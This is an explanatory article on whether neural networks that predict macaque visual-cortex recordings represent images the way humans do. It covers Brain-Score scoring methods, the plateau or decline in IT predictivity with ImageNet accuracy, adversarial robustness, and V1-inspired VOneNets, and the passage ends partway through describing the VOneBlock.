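# Models of primate visual cortex as a test of humanlike visual representation in neural networks

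## The visual pathway, the networks and the question

Models of the primate visual cortex are computer programs that predict how neurons in a monkey's brain respond to images. Many of the most successful are artificial neural networks that engineers trained to sort photographs into categories. Neuroscientists later compared these networks with recordings from the animals. A good match gives neuroscientists a working hypothesis about how the brain recognises objects. It might also serve as a test of whether a network processes images the way people do, which matters because networks that classify photographs well can still fail on images altered in ways a person doesn't notice. Whether it can serve as such a test depends on what the recordings measure and on what it means for a brain or a network to represent an object.

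### From the eye to the inferior temporal cortex

Primates recognise objects mainly through the ventral stream, a chain of cortical areas that runs forward from the back of the brain along its lower side. Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to V1, the primary visual cortex, and then through V2 and V4 to IT, the inferior temporal cortex. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) reports that each area responds about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, so that image-specific activity has reached much of IT about 100 milliseconds after light arrives at the eye. The paper's working hypothesis is that rapid recognition needs little more than this forward sweep, although each area also sends connections back to earlier ones.

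A V1 cell responds to an edge of a certain orientation in one small part of the visual field. Cells in V4 respond to the curvature of an object's boundary, and cells in IT combine signals over a larger area and respond to more complex shapes. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* (2026) summarises this progression. But few IT cells respond to only one object. A typical cell responds strongly to about a tenth of the object images shown, and only the joint activity of many cells identifies the object.

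Recognition is hard because one object almost never produces the same pattern of light twice. A car may be near or far, turned, in shadow, or in front of an unfamiliar building. In the retina and in V1, the activity patterns for all these views of the car are tangled with those for other objects, and no simple rule separates them. DiCarlo and colleagues report that a simple rule does work in IT, where a weighted sum of spike counts from a few hundred cells, followed by a threshold, identifies objects accurately across moderate changes of position, size and background. The same kind of sum also accounts for much of human performance on recognition tasks.

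Evidence from lesions and stimulation also suggests that inferior temporal (IT) cortex supports object recognition. Lesions in IT can leave a monkey able to see but poor at telling complex objects apart, and stimulating IT neurons biases what the animal reports seeing. The deficits after lesions are not always severe, and some studies found none, perhaps because the animals could solve the task another way.

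### What an electrode array records

Many of the recordings come from electrode arrays, small grids of fine needles that a surgeon implants in the cortex. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, used two arrays of 99 channels each in the IT cortex of a monkey, with needles 1.5 millimetres long. The animal keeps its gaze on a point while images appear for 100 milliseconds each, with 100 milliseconds of grey in between. The experimenters count the spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal, that each electrode picks up between 70 and 170 milliseconds after an image appears. They start at 70 milliseconds because the signal takes that long to reach IT. One electrode may pick up several neighbouring neurons, so researchers often speak of "sites" instead of cells.

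A site's spike count for the same image varies from one showing to the next. The variation is roughly Poisson, so the variance is about equal to the mean. A site that averages four spikes for an image will typically stray from that average by about two spikes on a given showing. Experimenters therefore repeat the images and average the counts. For the IT data in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, two monkeys viewed each image between 25 and 50 times, which would reduce the uncertainty in that four-spike average to 0.4 spikes or less. This produces a table of average counts for 5,760 images at 168 IT sites, and a model of IT has to predict the numbers in such a table. Counting discards the timing of spikes within the window, but DiCarlo and colleagues judge the loss small, since finer timing adds little information about which object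 is present.

Newer datasets are larger. Papale, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An extensive dataset of spiking activity to reveal the syntax*, recorded responses to more than 25,000 natural images in V1, V4 and IT. Showing so many images left less time for repeats. *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data* (2026) describes how the two monkeys saw most images once and only a set of 100 test images 30 times each. *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence* (2026) adds recordings from earlier areas, with 8,794 units from V1, V2 and V4 and a common set of 1,000 images.

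Researchers use macaques in place of humans because surgeons do not implant electrode arrays in healthy people just for such experiments. Behaviour gives the substitution decent support, since macaques and people tend to find the same images hard, with an image-by-image correlation of 0.77 in *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques*. The anatomical correspondence is less certain. IT probably corresponds to the human lateral occipital cortex and the area around it, a homology that DiCarlo and colleagues call likely but not well established.

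### Networks that classify photographs

An image classifier starts from a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, the type neuroscientists have compared most often with the ventral stream, the first layer slides a set of small filters over the grid and outputs one map per filter. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's maps, with simple nonlinear steps in between, until a final layer (the decoder) turns the last set of numbers into a score for every category. Training uses many labelled photographs to adjust the filters in small steps that reduce the loss, a number that is high when the correct category gets a low score. The photographs usually come from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. ImageNet accuracy is the share of photographs not used in training for which the correct category gets the highest score. Ordinary training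 uses no brain data, which is why a match with the brain is interesting. Guo and colleagues loosely liken IT to the layer just before the decoder, because in both cases a weighted sum is enough to identify the category.

### Small changes that alter the answer

For most photographs that such a network classifies correctly, there is a very small change that would make it misclassify the photograph. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to alter the network's output. The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest change the attack may make. A norm measures the size of a change by combining the changes to individual pixel values. Under the L∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single value, so the attack may change every pixel by the full budget at once. Under the L2 norm, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attack can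 change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, and S the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ that makes the loss as large as possible with the weights fixed. The outer minimisation is the defence, which finds weights that keep the average loss low on those worst-case images.

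For a large network the inner problem has no practical exact solution, so attackers approximate it, most often by projected gradient descent (PGD). This is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker uses the network's own gradients, which give the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if each pixel value changed slightly. Each step has the form

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

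The attacker moves every pixel value by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. If the new image lies outside the budget, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest allowed image. The attacker then repeats the process. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points for several images and found that it kept ending at about the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would find much worse perturbations, but this remains unproven. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Because any search can miss the worst perturbation in the budget, robust accuracy is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against that perturbation.

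In adversarial training, engineers attack the current images at each training step and then train the network to classify the perturbed versions correctly. In 2017, this method gave 46% accuracy under a strong white-box attack on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) lists its drawbacks as heavy computation, lower accuracy on clean images, and a tendency to overfit to the kind of perturbation used in training.

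An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, which makes 255 steps from dark to full brightness, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step is 1/255. The weakest L∞ attack in Dapello and colleagues had a budget of 1/1020, a quarter of one step, which is too fine for such a file to record. Their comparison also included networks with adversarial training at 4/255 and 8/255, or four and eight steps. Eight steps is about 3% of the full range. For the L2 norm, Guo and colleagues give the example of turning a single pixel from black to white, which has an L2 size of 1.73, the square root of three, because three colour values each change by 1. A perturbation of size 1, spread over the image, is barely noticeable to people.

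### The plate and its outline

A person still sees the same thing in an image with such a perturbation. Philosophers of perception distinguish distal properties, which belong to things in the world, from proximal ones, which belong to the light at the eye or, for a network, to the pixels. A round dinner plate projects a circle onto the retina when seen from directly above and an ellipse when seen from a chair at the table. This outline is proximal and changes whenever the head moves, but the person sees a round plate each time because roundness is a distal property that stays the same. Perceptual constancy is the capacity to pick out the same distal property while the proximal stimulus varies widely. Other well-studied cases are colour constancy under different lighting and size constancy at different distances.

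The capacity is an achievement because the retinal image does not determine what is out there. An oval dish facing the viewer can project the same ellipse as a slanted round plate, so the visual system has to get from an ambiguous image to one of its many possible causes.

Tyler Burge, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, treats constancy as the mark of perceptual representation. According to a review of his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he contrasts an amoeba's sensitivity to light, which only registers stimulation, with perception, in which an animal can represent a thing or a property as the same across very different stimulation. Burge holds that constancy is sufficient for perception and conjectures that it is also necessary. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*, Burge and Muñoz-Suárez (2014)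 discuss why proximal stimulation is a poor candidate for what perception is about: animals eat, mate and navigate among physical things, and the properties of those things shape what their perceptual states represent.

A network could have constancy without adversarial robustness, or adversarial robustness without constancy. Constancy requires the network to give the same answer when the pixels change a great deal, while adversarial robustness requires the same answer when they change very little but in the way most likely to cause an error.

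### From a neural match to humanlike vision

The reasoning that would take a researcher from brain recordings to a conclusion about what a network represents runs as follows.

1. Primates perceive distal objects, and activity in IT underlies this perception.
2. The activity of a network layer predicts the activity in IT.
3. So the layer represents what IT represents.
4. So the network represents distal objects.

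To measure how well a network predicts neural responses, researchers fit a mapping, usually linear, from a layer's activity to neurons' spike counts for some images, then test its predictions on other images. The layer and its mapping together are called an encoding model, and the model's success on the new images is called its neural predictivity. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks partly by this measure.

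Inferring shared representation from prediction is a bigger step, because two sets of numbers can rise and fall together over a collection of photographs without representing the same thing. If the photographs showed every plate from above, a layer that detected circular outlines could predict the activity of a cell that responded to round plates, and we couldn't tell the difference from the score. The final step also requires that the network use the information in the layer when it classifies images.

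By the same reasoning, a network that represents the world as humans do should resist the perturbations that humans ignore. Adversarial perturbations generally do not look to humans like the category that the network wrongly reports, and Dapello and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks rely on some visual features that people do not use. This reasoning led them to develop VOneNets, which have a simulated V1 as their first stage. Guo and colleagues describe a general belief that imitating the neural representations of primates will make artificial vision robust.

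That belief assumes that the responses of primate neurons barely change under perturbations this small. Experiments on IT before Guo and colleagues' work had used much larger changes, such as scrambling an image or moving the object, and had not settled whether the assumption was true.

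## How networks are scored against recordings, and how the scores have moved

The belief that brain-like networks will be robust assumes that we can measure how brain-like a network is. The usual measure is neural predictivity, which reduces thousands of spike counts and millions of network activations to one number in several steps. Researchers have some freedom at each step, so two groups can score the same network on the same recordings and publish different numbers.

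### From two sets of responses to one score

Researchers run the network on images that a monkey has already seen. For each image, they have the average spike count at every recording site and the activity of every unit in the network.

Next, researchers pick the layer to compare with a given area. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a 50-layer network should correspond to IT, so they try all of them. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, scored more than 600 networks on eight datasets and chose each layer using only the images set aside for fitting. They divided these images into five parts, fitted a mapping on four and tested it on the fifth, repeated this until each part had been used for testing, and kept the layer with the best average score. Some other groups report the highest test score of any layer. This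 slightly inflates every network's score, because with enough layers one of them will do well partly by luck.

The mapping predicts the response at site n to image x as a weighted sum:

$$\hat y_n(x)=w_n^{\top}z(x)+b_n$$

Here z(x) is the list of activations in the chosen layer, w_n holds one weight for each activation, and b_n is a constant. Minimising the squared error on the fitting images is not enough to find good weights, because a layer usually has far more units than the experiment has images. Gokce and colleagues reduce each layer to 30,000 numbers, which is still more than ten times the 2,880 fitting images in one widely used IT dataset. With more weights than images, many different sets of weights reproduce the fitting data exactly, including its noise, and most of them predict new images badly.

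Ridge regression deals with this by adding a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w_n,\,b_n}\ \sum_{x\in\text{fit}}\big(y_n(x)-\hat y_n(x)\big)^2+\alpha\lVert w_n\rVert^2$$

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty, and researchers choose the value that best predicts responses to fitting images left out of the regression. Partial least squares, which Brain-Score adopted in 2018, instead finds a small number of weighted combinations of the layer's units that vary most closely with the neural responses, and the regression uses only those. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) follow the Brain-Score procedure with 25 combinations in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*.

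The mapping is kept linear because a sufficiently flexible one could compute a neuron's response from almost any description of the image, and the score would then tell us little about the network. A linear mapping can only reweight what the layer already makes available, but thousands of adjustable weights still make it quite flexible. Yerxa and colleagues tested this by limiting the number of units the regression could use. With few units, a trained network scored clearly higher in V1 than an untrained network with random weights. The untrained network came close only when the regression could use hundreds of units.

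The researchers then use the weights to predict the responses to held-out images and compute the Pearson correlation r between predicted and observed responses. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

A perfect model would still fall short of 1, because the observed averages contain some of the variation between showings. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that variation. Suppose a site's true average response varies across images with variance σ_s², its response to one image varies between showings with variance σ_e², and the experimenters average over k showings. The highest expected correlation is then

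$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2/k}}$$

If a site averages four spikes with Poisson noise, σ_e² is about 4. If its true averages also differ between images by a standard deviation of 1.5 spikes, the ceiling is 0.60 with one showing per image and 0.97 with 30. Papale and colleagues repeated only their test images because noise in the responses to those images lowers the correlation directly, whereas a regression over some 22,000 fitting images averages out much of the noise. Gokce and colleagues give an average ceiling of 0.98 for Papale's recordings. For the human datasets in the same study, which come from brain scanners and from sensors outside the skull, the averages lie between 0.30 and 0.55.

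Dividing by the ceiling corrects for the noise, and taking the median over sites stops a few very badly predicted ones from dominating the result:

$$\text{score}=\operatorname{median}_n\left(\frac{r_n}{c_n}\right)$$

For a site with a raw correlation of 0.55 and a ceiling of 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.55/0.80, or 0.69. Its square, 0.47, is the share of explainable variance that the model accounts for. Explainable variance is the part of the variation in the site's responses across images that would recur if the experimenters repeated the session.

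The same recording site could score 0.69 in some papers and 0.47 in others, because only some square the ratio of the raw correlation to the ceiling. In the sample result in Brain-Score's documentation, a raw correlation of 0.225 and a ceiling of 0.816 give a final score of 0.076 after squaring. Gokce and colleagues leave the ratio unsquared and average over sites instead of taking the median. Other groups correlate ranks instead of raw values. A score of 0.5 may therefore mean a better fit in one paper than in another, and scores are safe to compare only within a study.

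Scores also depend on the amount of neural data and the type of mapping. In the 2026 study by Gokce and colleagues, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images used to fit the mapping, and this had a larger effect than the size of the network or the amount of data used to train it. Without changing the recordings or retraining the network, they also replaced the linear mapping with one that first learns which parts of the image to weight, and shared that step between the two monkeys. This raised the average score on Papale and colleagues' recordings from 0.80 to 0.85.

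### What Brain-Score tests

Brain-Score was set up to make such comparisons consistent. Anyone can submit a network, and the platform runs every network through the same tests. *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2020) argues that a model that captures one experiment in one brain region explains little about vision as a whole. It proposes combining experiments from many laboratories and testing every model on the full set. The results form a table with a row for each network and a column for each test. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) describes the tests as neural, behavioural or engineering. Brain-Score had more than 100 benchmarks by June 2026, according to the project's description of its code, as reproduced in Good First Issue's *brain-score repositories*. Researchers can run only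 some of these on their own machines and have to submit the network to the website for the rest, which makes it harder to tune a network to the tests.

A handful of datasets recur in most published comparisons. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, set them out:

| Test | Recordings or behaviour | Images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 102 single neurons | 315 textures |
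| V2 | 103 single neurons | the same textures |
| V4 | 88 electrode sites | 2,560 objects on backgrounds |
| IT | 168 electrode sites | the same objects |
| Behaviour | primates' confusions between objects | 240 objects on backgrounds |

For each neural test, the researchers fit the mapping on 90% of the images, predict the neural responses to the other 10%, and repeat this ten times. For the behavioural test, which uses no neural recordings, they train a simple classifier on the network's activity for 2,160 labelled images and check whether it confuses the same objects that primates confuse. In 2026 Gokce and colleagues still took their older V1, V2, V4 and IT recordings from the platform, and used them alongside Papale and colleagues' newer set.

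The V1 and V2 image set consists of synthetic textures and scrambled versions of them. The V4 and IT images are greyscale renderings of 64 three-dimensional models from eight categories, which the experimenters shifted, resized and rotated, then pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. A good score on the V4 and IT images is better evidence of how a network responds to isolated objects in unusual settings than of how it responds to photographs, where objects usually match their surroundings.

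### Rising scores, 2014 to 2018

The method became popular because Daniel Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 that units in networks trained to recognise objects respond to images in ways similar to neurons in IT. According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), a network trained only to classify objects predicted the neurons better than a network trained directly to predict them. If training on object recognition alone produces IT-like responses, then perhaps evolution and development shaped IT for object recognition. The result also suggested an easy research programme, since engineers were already working on better classifiers and neuroscientists could test each new one.

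For a few years, networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately also tended to predict IT better, and one early Brain-Score analysis found an overall correlation of 0.92 between the two. But Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, already noticed that the link weakened at about 70% ImageNet accuracy, and that some smaller networks matched the brain better than many of the best classifiers did. They concluded that further progress would need guidance from neuroscience as well as engineering.

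### The reversal

Five years later, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) argued in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* that the relation had turned negative. In Brain-Score results for 104 networks on three IT datasets, the best IT fit at a given ImageNet accuracy fell as accuracy rose.

They then tested 135 networks on a different kind of recording, from two monkeys with 32-channel arrays in face patches, small regions of IT that respond more to faces than to most other things. Each monkey saw only 14 images, but the experimenters varied where each image appeared relative to the monkey's gaze, so that over many showings every part of it fell within the area the neurons respond to. This let them map which parts of each image drive each recording site. To score a network, the researchers divided its activity into matching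 patches, 4,046 for one monkey and 1,134 for the other, and predicted the responses to the patches of an image left out of the fit.

Again, the best fits came from networks of moderate accuracy. ConvNeXt-tiny, a small network with 74.3% ImageNet accuracy, predicted the responses as well as a very large network with 84.9%. The pattern also held for newer architectures and for networks trained on more data, without labels, or adversarially. The maps suggest that responses to the background are one reason. The neurons responded to faces, other objects, and cues that usually accompany faces, but in the most accurate networks, the units that fitted them best also responded strongly to the background.

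Linsley, Feng and Serre extended the analysis in 2025. In the updated Brain-Score results, the best fit to IT rises with ImageNet accuracy until about 70%, where networks explain roughly half of the neural variance, and then falls. The network at the turning point contains a simulated V1. They also tested several hundred networks from a public library that runs them all in the same way, which avoids some of the quirks of anonymous Brain-Score submissions. On a version of ImageNet that allows for several objects in one picture, 111 of these networks classified about as well as people, and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

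The same analysis looked for design choices that might explain which networks fit IT well. Among the less accurate networks, higher ImageNet accuracy and more training data were both associated with a better fit. Among the more accurate ones, the number of layers or parameters, the architecture and the variety of the training data made no detectable difference.

### Training networks to look where people look

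If accurate networks fit IT badly because they rely on the wrong parts of the image, training them to use the right parts should improve the fit. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this with the neural harmonizer, a training method that uses data from people but not monkeys. The data come from ClickMe, an online game in which players mark the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object. Averaging the marks across players gives an importance map φ for each image.

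The network has an importance map of its own. It consists of the gradients of the network's answer with respect to the pixels, and g(f_θ, x) denotes this map for network f_θ and image x. The harmonizer adds the mismatch between the two maps to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\lVert \big(z\,P_i\,g(f_\theta,x)\big)^{+}-\big(z\,P_i\,\phi\big)^{+}\Big\rVert_2+\mathcal L_{\text{class}}(f_\theta,x,y)+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

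P_i blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of N scales, so the comparison covers both coarse layout and fine detail. The function z rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which makes human marks and network gradients comparable. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, leaving the parts of above-average importance. The second term is the ordinary classification loss, and the third penalizes large weights. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. About 200,000 ImageNet photographs had human maps, and for the others the network learned from the category label alone.

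The researchers trained six networks with quite different designs in this way. The harmonized networks predicted the neurons better than the best ordinary networks at all three recording locations, with average t values between 5.3 and 6.9, and they kept their ImageNet accuracy. Because the architectures were standard, the poor fit of ordinary networks probably comes more from their training than from their architecture.

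A t value, though, shows that a difference is reliable without showing how large it is. The harmonizer can also be expected to do especially well on this test, because it corrects the error that these recordings are best at detecting. The spatial maps had revealed networks that respond too much to backgrounds, which players tend to ignore when they mark objects. The test doesn't measure how much the harmonizer would improve the fit to IT sites outside the face patches over thousands of images.

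### Decline or plateau

The face-patch recordings are narrow evidence for a claim about IT as a whole. They cover 95 sites in two animals and a total of 28 images. The experimenters located the recorded regions by their response to faces, and none of ImageNet's 1,000 categories is a face. The Brain-Score results don't have this weakness, but the networks in them differ in architecture, training data, image size and many smaller choices, any of which could explain a fall in fit among the most accurate networks.

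Gokce and Schrimpf avoided that problem by training more than 600 networks themselves, varying the size of the network and the amount of training data separately. With C as the training computation in units of 10¹³ operations, the curves that best describe their results are

$$S_{\text{neural}}=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16}\qquad S_{\text{behaviour}}=1-1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

By these formulas, going from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations raises the neural score from 0.35 to 0.42, and no amount of further computation would take it past 0.48. The behavioural score rises from 0.19 to 0.39 over the same range and keeps climbing. So as networks get larger, the way they confuse objects keeps becoming more like that of primates, even after their internal activity has almost stopped getting better at predicting primate neurons. The gains from scale were smallest in V1 and largest in IT. Gokce and Schrimpf count the 2023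 work by Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues among earlier reports of the same levelling off.

The larger study of 2026 found a plateau on all eight datasets, including Papale and colleagues' recordings from V1, V4 and IT. More accurate networks had higher average scores, but the gains shrank as accuracy increased. The type of curve that Gokce and colleagues fitted can rise or level off but cannot fall, so it would not reveal a gentle decline by itself. Their better evidence comes from 12 large networks that they left out of the fitting, some trained on more than two billion images. These networks' scores were close to the curve's predictions.

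The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Linsley and his co-authors draw their trend through the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy, whereas the scaling studies describe the typical network. A larger group of networks tends to have a higher best score, and researchers have built a great many networks of moderate accuracy, which alone could make Linsley's trend slope slightly downwards. Several of his group's striking comparisons, such as EVA-02 against MobileNetV3, are also between networks that fit the recordings about equally well, which a plateau would produce too.

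Many datasets, and groups that disagree about other things, have therefore established well that IT prediction has stopped improving with ImageNet accuracy. Whether it has declined is less certain. A decline appears in Brain-Score and in the spatially mapped recordings, and may be real for particular parts of IT, but it has not appeared in the controlled studies. Either way, higher ImageNet accuracy is no longer much reason to expect a network to predict IT better.

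Training directly on neural recordings raises the level at which scores plateau, though only slightly so far. Gokce and colleagues trained several networks further on a mixture of ImageNet and brain data. For one mid-sized network, the average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535 while ImageNet accuracy dropped from 78.3% to 76.9%. The improvement usually carried over to datasets not used in the training, even from human brain scans to electrode recordings from monkeys, and it was still growing when all the available recordings had been used.

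### What still separates one network from another

If accuracy no longer separates good models of IT from bad ones, another property might. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 networks on THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object that also supplied the images for Papale and colleagues' recordings. For each network, they measured how similarly the last layer before the output represented each pair of 22,248 photographs. They then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. One dimension might have high values for animals, another for food, and another for red things. They then checked how closely each dimension matched a dimension in every other network.

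Some dimensions recurred across most networks, and others appeared in only one. Networks whose dimensions were more widely shared better predicted activity in the IT cortex of two macaques, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 networks. How widely a network's dimensions were shared had essentially no relation to its ImageNet accuracy (a correlation of −0.04) or its number of parameters. Human raters could usually say what a widely shared dimension represented, most often a kind of object, but they could not interpret 78% of the least shared ones.

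One group of networks may inflate the correlation of 0.74. The 162 networks include 25 from the Taskonomy project, each trained on a single task such as removing noise from an image, and their dimensions were among the least shared. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), which compared networks with human visual cortex, found that Taskonomy networks consistently fitted worse than all the others. If these 25 networks also fitted poorly here, they would strengthen the correlation even if the relation among the other 137 were weak. Mahner and colleagues' second comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares dimensions within the same network. They split each network's dimensions into a more shared and a less shared half, and the more shared half predicted IT significantly better.

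Among ordinary networks, differences in score are small. Yerxa and colleagues observe that networks with the same architecture and training data tend to predict cortical responses about equally well, whatever task they learned, and that newer architectures bring large gains in computer vision but hardly any in neural predictivity. Yerxa and colleagues themselves still use AlexNet, a design from 2012. Gokce and colleagues add that architecture matters mainly when training data are scarce. With few images, convolutional networks score well ahead of transformers, a newer design without the built-in sliding filters, but with enough images the two reach similar scores. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found an early sign of this convergence in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting* (2021), which tested nine architectures on brain scans of people viewing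 62 object images.

The exceptions are mostly in the early areas. In Yerxa and colleagues' tests, an AlexNet with adversarial training predicted V1 and V2 clearly better than one with ordinary training. So did their own version, which learns each stage separately from short artificial videos. A set of hand-designed filters for edges of different orientations and widths predicted V1 better than every network that learned its filters from images.

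For the higher visual areas, neural predictivity is now a poor guide to which of the top networks is the better model. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, the networks that best fitted human visual cortex had quite different architectures, and they included some trained on captioned photographs and one trained on video. Networks with equal scores can still process images differently, so some researchers have turned to images designed to distinguish between them.

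Another response is to change the measure. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) considers only activity that bears on a choice between categories. It computes how strongly the activity for each image favours one category over another, and correlates these values between two brains or between a brain and a network. The correlation between two macaques was 0.57 when the researchers pooled 100 neurons per animal from V4 and IT, 0.63 for V4 alone and 0.41 for IT alone. Networks diverged from the monkeys on this measure, including those with adversarial training and those trained on much larger image collections. A network can evidently predict single neurons well without matching how strongly a monkey's visual cortex favours one category over another for each image.

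### Predicting neurons with very small models

The networks in all these comparisons have millions of parameters. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2026) showed that predicting a V4 neuron's responses doesn't require a system that can recognise objects. According to a 2023 preprint of the same work, the team recorded from three monkeys over 44 sessions with about 78,000 different images, some of which they chose between sessions as the most useful for training the current model.

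They first built a large model that passed the activity of a middle layer of ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, through a set of further networks trained on the V4 responses. For the median neuron, this model explained 60% of the explainable variance, compared with 45% for a linear mapping from ResNet50 alone. This partly overturns the 2014 result that training on recognition beat training on neurons. With enough recordings, training on neurons improves predictions a great deal, although the model still started from features that a classifier had learned.

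Next, they compressed the large model by running it on 12 million photographs and training a small five-layer network to reproduce its predictions for one neuron. Then they removed filters that contributed little, retrained the network, and stopped when performance had dropped by 5%. The final models have roughly 12,000 parameters each, about 5,000 times fewer than the large model's 60 million, and a median of 164 filters. These models explained 55% of the explainable variance, still well above ResNet50. The large model was necessary because a small network trained directly on the recordings overfitted and explained only 11%.

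Each compact model predicts one neuron, so a fair comparison with a classifier would need one model for every neuron in V4. The models use similar filters in their early layers, though, and differ mainly in how they combine them. A model of 164 filters, built to output a single firing rate, cannot recognise a car or a face, so its success in predicting a V4 neuron doesn't come from an ability to identify objects. Cowley and colleagues also report strong compression for IT, which matters more for the argument from neural match to object representation because, on that argument, IT is where objects are represented.

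In *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex*, Du reports that two convolutional layers are enough to predict the responses of V1 neurons in both mice and monkeys, with "minimodels" that explain about 70% of the neural variance.

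## A simulated V1 as the first stage of a network

V1 is simple enough that researchers can build a decent model of it by hand, without training. VOneNets put such a model in front of an ordinary image classifier. Dapello and colleagues built them after noticing that, among existing networks, those that better predicted the responses of V1 neurons were harder to fool.

### The correlation behind the design

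Dapello and colleagues compared 30 networks trained on ImageNet. Three were adversarially trained copies of ResNet50, and the other 27 covered most of the popular convolutional designs of the time. The recordings captured the responses of 102 V1 neurons to 450 images of textures and noise, each shown 20 times. The researchers used 135 of the images to choose each network's best layer and the other 315 to measure how much of the neurons' explainable variance that layer predicted.

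To measure robustness, they attacked each network with projected gradient descent under three norms and averaged its accuracy. They kept the changes to each image very small, with limits of 1/1020 under L∞, 0.15 under L2, and 40 under L1, which adds up the absolute changes to all the colour values. An input image has about 150,000 colour values, so an L1 limit of 40 allows an average change of less than 0.0003 to each. Larger limits reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to nearly zero, so their scores barely differ.

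The correlation between V1 fit and accuracy under attack was 0.85. Without the three adversarially trained networks it was 0.73, so V1 fit accounts for about half of the variation in robustness among the other 27. Differences in ordinary accuracy do not explain the correlation, which rose to 0.94 when the researchers divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images. But the 27 networks come from only a handful of design families, and networks from the same family are not independent evidence.

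A second set of recordings supports part of the pattern. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) found that adversarially trained versions of ResNet50 and ResNet18 predicted the responses of 166 V1 neurons better than the ordinary versions did. They looked for an explanation in spatial frequency, the number of light and dark cycles per degree of the visual field. In the layers that best matched V1, many units of the ordinary networks preferred the finest stripes in the test, which few V1 cells do. Adversarial training moved these preferences towards those of real cells, which makes sense because an attacker has less to exploit in a visual system that ignores very fine detail. The similarity score rose from 0.76 to 0.82 in ResNet50, but only from 0.77 to 0.79 in ResNet18, a rise smaller than the spread between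 repeats of the test.

Kong and colleagues found a related difference in how a population's activity spreads over its principal components, the independent patterns of variation ranked from largest to smallest. In V1, the variance of the n-th component falls roughly as

$$\lambda_n\propto n^{-\alpha}$$

with α at or slightly above 1. According to a theory from earlier work on mice, an α below 1 means that too much of the activity encodes fine detail, so that minute changes to an image can produce very large changes in the response. All the networks had an α well below 1, and adversarial training raised it slightly.

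Engineers used adversarial training to make networks robust, and the networks' fit to V1 improved as a side effect. That leaves open whether a better V1 fit would make a network more robust. Researchers tested this with VOneNets by using a simulated V1 as the first stage and then measuring the network's robustness.

### Inside the VOneBlock

Dapello and colleagues make a VOneNet by replacing the first block of an ordinary classifier with the VOneBlock. They assume that the input image, which is 224 by 224 pixels, covers 8 degrees of the visual field, or 28 pixels per degree.

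The first stage is a bank of Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges, and it has long served as a description of what a V1 cell responds to:

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\!\left[-\frac12\left(\frac{x_\theta^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y_\theta^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right]\cos(2\pi f x_\theta+\varphi)$$

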